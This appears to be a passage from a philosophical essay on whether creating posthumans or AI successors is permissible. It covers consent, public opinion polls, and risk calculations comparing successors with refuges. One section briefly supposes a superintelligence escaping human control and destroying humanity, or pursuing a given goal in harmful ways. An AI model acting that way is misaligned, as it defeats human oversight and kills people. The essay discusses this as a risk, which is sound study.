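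That doesn't make the procedure wrong, since many people think an adult may choose to die, at least when she is already terminally ill. But it means the volunteer is creating a person, as parents do. If the new person woke up in constant pain, nobody could tell him that he had accepted the risk. Walker points out that none of us consented to being born, so the new person's lack of consent can't by itself make the procedure wrong, but the volunteer's consent would no longer be enough to justify it.

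Walker thinks the objection can be overcome. He imagines that a man has a flesh-eating disease and that Martian scientists replace his limbs, organs and finally neurons with artificial parts that work just as well. His friends notice no difference, so it seems he can survive without remaining a member of Homo sapiens. The example is persuasive that a person can survive a change in what he is made of. However, the man's mind works the same way throughout, while the graft is meant to change how the volunteer's mind works.

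If survival depends on changing slowly, as gradualism holds, the volunteer has no right to become posthuman overnight, but Walker thinks she could still claim a right to reach that state through many small operations. He also doubts that sudden change must be fatal. He imagines a species, Homo lamarkian, whose two-day-old babies turn overnight into adults who have fully mastered their language and culture. It would not be absurd for them to regard the baby and the adult as the same individual. Critics might reply that this change is natural and brain surgery is not. Walker answers that our own decisions could guide our development as genes guide a caterpillar's.

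The speed and naturalness of a change don't seem to determine whether a person survives it. Dementia is slow and natural, yet relatives sometimes feel they lost a person years before she died. A two-day-old baby can perhaps survive a sudden transformation because it has almost no memories or plans to lose, but a woman of 50 has many.

Small steps have the advantage that the volunteer can stop. But by the fiftieth operation, the earlier ones will have shaped her, and she may welcome something that would have horrified her at the start. Education can have the same effect, so this doesn't invalidate her later choices, but it means her original consent can't cover the whole process.

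A volunteer for destructive uploading cannot stop halfway. Suppose she has 40 years left and the upload would run for 1,000. If *s* is the probability that the upload would be her, uploading gives her an expected 1,000*s* years, which is more than 40 if *s* is above 4 per cent. Someone who was almost sure that uploading would kill her might therefore still agree to it.

Uploading differs from an ordinary drug trial, in which later patients can learn from earlier ones whether the drug works. An upload would remember signing the consent form and would sincerely report having survived, whether or not the original person had, so even a million such reports would be little evidence that anyone had lived through the procedure. People can still consent to it if they understand this, but a company that sold uploading as a proven way to live longer would be obtaining their consent by deception.

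### Parents who alter an embryo

When parents alter an embryo, the child bears most of the risk and cannot be asked for consent. Parents make medical decisions for their children because someone has to, but they are supposed to decide for the child's good. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Their parents had signed a form that described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. Describing the work more honestly would have shown the parents more respect, but it would not have justified exposing the girls to unknown dangers when safer ways to prevent infection already existed.

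When someone cannot consent, the usual substitute is to ask whether she would have agreed. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would almost certainly agree if she could. Parents who corrected a fatal mutation could say the same about their child. This is harder to say about a dangerous attempt to give a healthy child a posthuman intellect. She might well be glad if it succeeded, but she might also have been glad to be ordinary, and she would have good reason to complain if it failed.

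Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That someone would have agreed to a decision can show that it was reasonable, but not that the person made it. Parents should therefore normally let a child choose an enhancement for herself later if it would also work on adults. The decision about neural grafts might be left until then. Changes to the genes that control early brain growth would have to be made before the child could choose, so they would need a much stronger justification.

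### Reproductive liberty and successors

Some parents would claim a right to decide what kind of children to have. Walker distinguishes this from the right to enhance oneself and thinks it much more doubtful. He gives the example of parents who want a blind child and have a surgeon remove a fetus's eyes. The example shows that parents may not harm their children, but it doesn't show that they have no right to choose their children's traits, because the surgeon takes away sight the child would have had and a successful enhancement takes away nothing comparable.

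Creating successors goes a step further than choosing a child's traits. A United Nations conference in Tehran in 1968 proclaimed that parents have a right to decide "the number and the spacing of their children", but this does not settle what kind of children they may have. People usually defend reproductive liberty in two ways. One is that pregnancy takes place in a woman's body, so others should not control it. This argument does not apply to building an artificial mind in a data centre. The other is that raising a family is central to many people's lives. This might protect a couple who brought up an artificial child at home, but hardly a company that ran a million copies of an artificial worker.

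The right to have children also does not include endangering other people. Nobody would think a couple entitled to conceive by a method that had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in their town. If creating an artificial child were comparably dangerous, wanting to be parents would not excuse its creators.

Reproductive liberty does more to protect people who want ordinary human children. It would bar a government from sterilising them merely because most voters preferred successors. Shiller also excludes such force and would let people go on having natural children. However, if everyone freely chose artificial children, humanity would end without anyone deciding that it should.

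### A laboratory that endangers its neighbours

The neighbours of a dangerous laboratory can be asked for their consent, although they will seldom all agree. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and some scientists feared that it might release a new disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up mostly of laypeople. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

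Some residents presumably still objected, so not everyone consented. But experts on both sides had to explain themselves in public, the council could have refused, and voters could remove the councillors. Anyone who remained frightened could also move away, though moving is expensive and some people can't afford it.

A laboratory could instead pay its neighbours to accept the risk. A well-informed resident who freely takes the money has consented, but one who refuses it has not, even if the laboratory posts her a cheque anyway. Payment also tends to shift risk to the poor, who may accept a small sum because they need it badly. It would be especially hard to use payment to justify a project to make posthumans if most of the neighbours could never afford to become posthuman themselves.

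### A project that endangers everyone

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and the test went ahead without anyone asking the public. If they had been wrong, a handful of people working in secret would have made a fatal decision for everyone.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) raises a similar worry about merging humans with AI. It presents a case for pursuing the merger but warns that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms, often without adequate deliberation. One can therefore welcome posthumans and still doubt that their makers have the authority to create them.

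In October 2025, a group of public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They were right to ask for public support as well as safety, because imposing even a small risk can be wrong. But they did not specify whose support is needed or how strong it should be.

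Annas and colleagues want a body representing everyone to decide about altering the species, but no such body exists. Even a unanimous American vote would leave out the roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, so Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people have as much weight as India's 1.4 billion. Even a fair world referendum would leave out children, who have the most years to lose.

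### Majority rule and unanimity

Suppose everyone has 40 years left and a project has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, 60 per cent of people will have 400 years, while the rest will still have 40. The project raises life expectancy for the 60 per cent from 40 years to 320 and lowers it for the others to 32. If everyone votes to maximise their own life expectancy, it passes by 60 to 40.

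Winning this vote would not entitle the majority to go ahead. When a democratic majority imposes a tax that some people hate, those people keep their basic rights and may win the next election. Extinction would leave no one to hold another election. In this example, the majority would also be risking other people's lives solely for its own benefit.

The majority could offer the others a share. Since 0.8 × 50 = 40, anyone promised 50 years if the project succeeded would break even. This would answer the complaint that only some people gain. But a woman who preferred 40 fairly safe years to a gamble on 50, or even on 400, would still not have agreed. The ex ante test is about whether the risk is in her interests, not whether she has accepted it.

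A majority has a better claim when everyone shares the risk and the benefits, and people disagree only about whether the benefits are worth the risk. Some decision has to be made, and giving each person one vote treats them as equals. But going ahead, unlike waiting, exposes the minority to a risk they rejected. If 30 passengers on a bus want to jump a rising drawbridge and 10 don't, the driver should let the 10 off first, but people can't opt out of a risk to the whole planet.

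A dying person will answer that waiting is also fatal. People who reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it will give her death the same weight as the deaths the project might cause. Those who accept the distinction can reply that her disease will kill her if we wait, whereas the project might kill people who would otherwise have lived. I think the second view better explains why we don't let patients endanger strangers to save themselves.

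If each person may refuse, the decision may require a unanimous vote, which is practically impossible. Even if each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about e⁻⁸, or 0.03 per cent. A rule of unanimity would also have prevented the first railways and power stations, and it would let any one person demand a fortune for their vote.

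Requiring everyone's consent for every risk would rule out even the small risks that people impose on one another in return for shared benefits, such as those of traffic. The larger a risk is and the harder it is to avoid, the stronger the case for giving a veto to those who would lose from it. Majority rule allows too much because a vote can't justify exposing a minority to a serious risk of death merely so that posthumans may exist, when the minority would get nothing in return.

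### What people think about human extinction

Experiments on public opinion give some evidence about whether people would accept such projects. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, 78 per cent of whom said human extinction would be bad. They then tested Parfit's comparison on British and American adults and Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately killed 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that killed everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second difference was greater.

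Other participants saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth they read that surviving humans would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

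| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% |
| Zebras die | 44.3% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| People become sterile | 46.6% | 28.8% | Not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50.3% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| Utopian future for survivors | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

For the American adults, the difference between death and sterility was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered preventing existential catastrophes their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

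The results suggest that most people think first of the victims, and think more about humanity's future when nobody dies or somebody reminds them of it. They do not show what people think of succession. The utopian version said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if everybody died, whereas successors might preserve both. The sterility was also a catastrophe that people did not choose.

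Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants about extinction within the next 100 years. Among the Americans, 68.6 per cent said it would be bad and 6.5 per cent said it would be good. Among the Chinese participants, the figures were 69.9 and 9.1 per cent. The rest said neither. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a gentle ending.

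In the same research, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In the first American sample, 62.7 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### What people think about superintelligence

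More recent polls ask about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and organised the October statement, so its wording deserves attention. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 per cent wanted it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

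Sixty-six per cent of respondents considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason against superhuman AI, and 65 per cent said the same about the replacement of human decision-making. People seemed to mind losing control about as much as dying out. Many also saw the appeal of becoming posthuman. Fifty-eight per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53 per cent said the same about expanding human capabilities and consciousness.

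Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, went further than the poll when he said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, but the other 95 per cent included people who were unsure and people who would have left its development to normal business processes.

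Other surveys show less hostility to AI in general. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), US adults saw both risks and benefits in AI. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, in which 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. The proposal did not imply that humans would disappear. By contrast, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026 people were somewhat comfortable with giving AI a role but not the final decision. The difference may be due to the respondents' ages or the wording of the questions.

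People who fear that AI will cause extinction don't always treat it as an important political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title is unfair to these voters, because someone can care about a danger and still put rent and health first.

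### Whether opinion can make a risk permissible

None of these surveys asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of death for posthumans to exist, so the results don't show how many would. Builders still can't assume that the public is on their side, since nearly two-thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents opposed superhuman AI at least until someone had shown it to be safe. A builder who relies on hypothetical agreement needs to explain why people would change their minds if they knew more. In the Institute's survey, the respondents who knew most about what AI could already do were more likely than others to see extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

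Public opinion also matters because a project might harm people by going against their wishes. If most people would be miserable to see humanity replaced, even a peaceful succession would do great harm. But they could be wrong about whether succession is impermissible, just as majorities have been wrong about slavery. Majority support for a lethal project would also not amount to consent from everyone else. Even people who tell a pollster they support the project have not thereby agreed to take the risk themselves.

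## Creating successors as insurance against human extinction

People usually cite the value of human life as a reason not to take risks in creating posthumans. But if humanity is likely to destroy itself anyway, the same value might be a reason to create them. Posthumans might prevent the catastrophe and save human lives. Or they might survive it and carry on some of what humans cared about, which would be more like life insurance, because the benefit goes to someone other than the person who dies.

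### Walker's "Ship of Fools"

Mark Walker hopes that posthumans would prevent the extinction of civilisation. His 2009 essay "Ship of Fools" calls transhumanism the best bet for doing so. In a passage that First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes, he admits that creating posthumans "may be a very dangerous social experiment" but argues that not trying is even more dangerous.

1. Technology, above all biotechnology, will enable more and more people to destroy civilisation.
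2. Giving up the technology is not realistic.
3. Allowing the technology but forbidding its use to alter people would leave the danger in place.
4. Posthumans could be wiser and more virtuous than we are, and could do little more harm than humans will soon be able to do anyway.
5. Therefore, creating posthumans is less dangerous than the alternatives.

The spread of dangerous knowledge matters because even very rare malice could end civilisation if enough people had the means. Suppose that a million people could make a virus that would end civilisation, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it. The chance of a release within a year would be about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and a reader of The New Atlantis complained that Walker had made no effort to find out from experts how serious the danger was.

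Walker rejects giving up the technology because every country would have to destroy its tools and knowledge, and none would do so without assurances about the others. He adds that Prohibition failed in America partly because the equipment and know-how for brewing were everywhere. His argument against a total ban is convincing, but governments have other options. They restrict access to plutonium and smallpox while allowing research in physics and biology, and they could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

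Fukuyama's position is roughly to forbid only the alteration of people. Walker replies that the techniques that produce medicines can also produce weapons, whether or not anyone uses them to enhance people. That is true, but it shows only that such a ban is not enough, not that lifting it would help.

Whether creating posthumans would help depends on what they would be like. A critic in The New Atlantis called Walker's argument close to a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that if we make wiser and better beings, they will act more wisely and better. The critic also doubted that we would recognise posthuman virtue, just as his cat doesn't understand that he is doing her a favour by feeding her less than she would like. The comparison suggests that we might be unable to tell whether posthumans were treating us well, but not that they would treat us badly, since the cat is better off.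 The critic also disputed Walker's claim that humans have nearly reached the limit of their capacity for evil. Advances in neuroscience, for example, might make new forms of pain and degradation possible.

Even perfectly virtuous posthumans would not remove the danger, because the humans who might release a virus would remain. Suppose that enhancement made 900,000 of the million people in the example harmless. The remaining 100,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year and a 63 per cent chance within a decade. Enhancement would therefore have to reach nearly everyone, probably by force, or posthumans would have to police everyone else. Making people cleverer without making them morally better would increase the danger, since more of them could make the virus. Lavazza and Vilaça cite Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who think it urgent for similar reasons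 to improve people's moral character by biological means.

It is also unclear whom Walker's plan would save. The critic in The New Atlantis objected that posthumans would probably replace our civilisation instead of leading it through danger, and a writer in First Things joked that we can save humanity only by getting rid of it ourselves. The joke is unfair if humans live alongside posthumans or gradually become posthuman without anyone dying. But if enhancement led to the new species that Rueda describes, Walker's plan might save civilisation and still bring Homo sapiens to an end.

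### Copying people before they die out

Lavazza and Vilaça plan for the possibility that efforts to prevent human extinction fail. Because they think humans collectively have great intrinsic value, they want successors to preserve as much of that value as possible. They have in mind threats that develop slowly, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. A nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so humanity would have to keep some ready, and there would inevitably be few of them.

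The successors would be humanoid robots, many of them copies of particular people. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to study her sick daughter so closely that it could take the girl's place if she died. A robot would learn a person's posture, voice, tastes and affections by observing her, and would receive her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Lavazza and Vilaça don't expect anyone to upload a brain. Other robots, not modeled on anyone in particular, would have an average human psychology with some selected additions. As people died out, the robots could help the last survivors find suitable copies.

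Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of such robots, so somebody would have to choose whom to copy. They ask whether to exclude criminals, and whether to favour young people or older people with more experience. They wonder whether a society of kind, submissive Klaras would work, since people sometimes need to be tough. Nations with different religions and interests would be unlikely to agree on these questions in an emergency, so Lavazza and Vilaça would entrust them to a machine-learning algorithm. Experts would train it to identify the traits that best express the value of life on Earth and that would let the successors survive. People could vote on whether to rely on the algorithm, which would have to be explainable and free of discrimination.

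An algorithm would not settle the disagreement, because someone must first decide what counts as a flourishing society, and people with different values would choose different criteria. There is also no suitable data to train it on. A bank can train an algorithm to predict who will repay a loan because it has records of past loans, but there are no records of robot societies that thrived or collapsed after their makers died out.

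Lavazza and Vilaça prefer conscious successors but would accept unconscious ones. Unconscious robots could still treat each other well and add to knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again. The robots would then be valuable the way a seed bank is, and it would matter much less whether they felt anything. But this is a lot to hope for, since nobody has yet made a living cell from simple chemicals.

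### What the successors would be worth

A superintelligence that escaped human control could stop people from building successors or destroy those they had built. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a large enough network of successors might stop it. They suggest that, if the network failed, the superintelligence might itself be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had good descendants as well as bad ones. They add that a machine might destroy humanity by accident and leave enough computers for other successors.

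In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler objects that engineers could build a network able to stop a rogue superintelligence only if they had already solved the problem of making powerful AI safe. A network that could protect the robots should also be able to protect the humans. He also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would be much of a successor. In the usual scenario, an unconscious machine pursues a goal people gave it, but in a way nobody wanted, such as by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Erler is surely right that being made by humans isn't enough to make something a successor, since humans also make landmines.

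Erler also worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, when people could put the same effort into preventing it. He grants that having no fallback might be irresponsible, because prevention could fail, but he asks how valuable the world would be if the fallback worked. Suppose you could live many more years, but only as a sleepwalker, unaware of what you were doing. You might finish an ambitious novel, but neither you nor anyone else would consciously read it. Erler thinks few of us would want those years, and a planet of unconscious robots writing novels for each other seems no more valuable.

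Erler considers whether you could survive as an unconscious robot. You might, if a chain of memories, beliefs and desires makes you the same person over time, and if a machine can have these without experiencing anything. Your life might even go well if knowledge and achievement are good for people regardless of how they feel. Erler finds these assumptions interesting but not fully persuasive. He concludes that the proposal to create successors as insurance against extinction would be much stronger if they were conscious, though nobody yet knows how to make conscious successors or identify them with confidence. If people could survive as those successors, humanity would disappear without the loss of any individual, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

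### Danaher's artificial offspring

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that we have reason to create successors even if no catastrophe is approaching. He starts from Scheffler's infertile world and a companion story, in which you live a full life but know that everyone else will die 30 days after you do. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer would then lose much of her reason to continue. Danaher's argument, in shortened form, is as follows.

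1. The existence of beings like us after we die helps to make our present lives meaningful.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make such a future more likely.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than human children to provide such a future.
4. Therefore, we have reason to create artificial offspring.

By "beings like us", Danaher means beings who share our values and continue our projects, whatever their genes. Scheffler seems to have had only humans in mind. To defend the change, Danaher asks us to imagine that the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and that a computer virus will wipe them out 30 days after we die. He expects this to distress us about as much as Scheffler's original story. Perhaps it would, but people can be equally distressed by two losses, such as the deaths of a brother and a wife, without thinking that one could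 replace the other.

The claim that artificial offspring have better prospects depends on them being tougher. They wouldn't need food, water or oxygen, and could live long enough to travel to other stars before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Danaher also thinks they could be less easily distracted and less weak-willed than we are, and no woman would have to bear them. He doesn't want them to be much more intelligent than humans, in case they stopped caring about our projects. He also doesn't want them to replace human children, since both could exist together.

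Tougher offspring don't necessarily make the future safer, however. Danaher compares how well human and artificial offspring would survive, and considers the chance that the artificial ones would destroy the human ones only later, as an objection. He replies that we should proceed carefully, and that he claims only that we have a reason to create artificial offspring, which other considerations might outweigh. He answers the objection that the project would waste money by saying that people already waste money on things like social media apps, but that doesn't justify wasting more. The need to outlive the sun is no reason to hurry, because the Earth won't become too hot to live on for at least hundreds of millions of years.

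The danger is especially awkward for Danaher because he insists that the project would benefit people alive now by making their lives more meaningful, and these same people would die if it went wrong.

### A policy that raises the risk of death

Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of going extinct over some long period. Without successors, no one would be left to carry on after it. A project to create successors would add an independent 5 per cent risk that they destroy humanity, but they would survive half of the other catastrophes that could cause human extinction.

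The chance that humans would escape both dangers is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, so the risk of human extinction rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. The extinction would be final only if another catastrophe killed the successors as well, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

| | Humans survive | Only successors survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 90% | 0% | 10% |
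| With the project | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

This is a terrible way to protect human lives. The extra 4.5 percentage points of risk raise each person's chance of dying by nearly half, which comes to 360 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive.

For someone who mainly wants to protect what humans value, such as knowledge, friendship and music, creating successors may be good insurance, because it halves the chance that all of this disappears. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of this the successors would carry on. If a future with humans in it is worth 1, an empty one 0, and one with only successors *v*, then the expected value is 0.855 + 0.095*v* with the project and 0.9 without it. The project is therefore better if *v* is greater than about 0.47.

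That figure assumes all successors are equally good, which is too generous. In 4.5 of the 9.5 per cent of cases in which only successors survive, there is no other catastrophe, and they are alone because they destroyed humanity. Successors who did that probably didn't inherit our better qualities. If their future is worth nothing, the gain has to come from the other 5 per cent of cases, and *v* must exceed 0.045/0.05, or 90 per cent. Unconscious robots would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

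A high enough *v* still wouldn't justify the project to the people it endangers. Someone who buys life insurance for her children pays the premiums herself, whereas the builders would be risking other people's lives for the benefit of beings who might not otherwise exist.

### Keeping successors in reserve

This insurance is better if its builders can hold successors back until they are needed. They could build the successors but leave them switched off, as Lavazza and Vilaça suggest doing in case of a sudden catastrophe, or they could create them only once human extinction is certain or nearly certain.

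If *c* is the chance of another catastrophe, *r* is the added risk from the successors, and *s* is the share of other catastrophes they would survive, then *v* must exceed (1 − *c*)*r*/[(1 − *c*)*r* + *cs*]. In the table, *s* is always one half and all successors are equally good.

| Version | Chance of another catastrophe | Added risk | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors active from the start | 10% | 5% | 47% |
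| Successors built but switched off | 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Successors created when extinction is 90% likely | 90% | 5% | 1% |

Leaving robot successors switched off helps only if they stay off until humans are gone and someone or something then switches them on. An automatic trigger might mistake a long power cut for human extinction. The robots would also have to survive the catastrophe in storage and still work after years without maintenance. Engineers would have to run some of them to check that they worked, which would bring back part of the danger. If the robots were conscious when running, these tests would involve minds that the engineers meant to put back into storage.

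Waiting until extinction is nearly certain does the most to strengthen the case for creating successors, because little human future would then be left for them to destroy. Even successors worth very little would be better than nothing. The people still alive would keep their rights, so it would be wrong for the successors to take their food or hasten their deaths. But if the successors were safe for the survivors, it would be hard to oppose their creation for the sake of human life.

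It would be hard to know when that point had come. Leaders who had spent a fortune on successors might be tempted to declare the situation hopeless too soon, and people who believed them might give up on measures that could have saved lives. The robots would also take years to develop, so humanity would have to create most of the technology long before it was sure it needed them, and would take on some of the risk by doing so.

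### Refuges and prevention

Refuges may be a safer way to guard against extinction. A refuge could be an underground shelter or a remote settlement, with enough supplies to keep some people alive until the danger had passed. It would need to hold only a tiny fraction of humanity, by any of Torres's estimates of the smallest viable population. If refuges worked in half of all catastrophes, they would cut the risk of both human and final extinction to 5 per cent. They would then be as good as the successor project at preventing final extinction, and much better at preventing human extinction.

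Refuges don't have to be nearly that good. If they worked in only one catastrophe in ten, or if better prevention lowered the original danger from 10 to 9 per cent, humans would have a 91 per cent chance of surviving. The successor project would then be better only if *v* exceeded about 58 per cent, even assuming, generously, that successors who had killed us were as good as any others. This supports Erler's suggestion that spending the money on avoiding extinction would do more good. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves propose using well-designed algorithms now to help societies make better decisions about climate change and dangerous viruses, which doesn't require creating successors.

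A refuge would still leave most people outside to die, so it protects the species far better than it protects the people now alive. Unlike the successor project, however, it doesn't make anyone's death more likely, unless people become careless because they think humanity would survive a catastrophe anyway.

Refuges are also well suited to the slow threats that Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind. A threat slow enough to let people build a society of robots would also leave time to dig shelters. A virus can't infect people in a refuge it never reaches, and climate change would kill everyone only if it made every habitable place on Earth deadly. Lavazza and Vilaça would consider replacement only once warming was irreversible and nobody could move to another planet. They should probably add the condition that nobody could survive in a refuge on Earth.

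Successors have an advantage if the Earth becomes uninhabitable for longer than any store of food could last. Robots with a lasting source of power might wait thousands of years. But they would not have to replace humanity. If engineers learned to grow babies outside the womb, robots could guard frozen human embryos and raise the children once the air was fit to breathe. This would be a strange and perhaps cruel way to grow up, and nobody should have children this way while there is any better one. But it would preserve the human species, and the machines would only need to be competent nurses and teachers.
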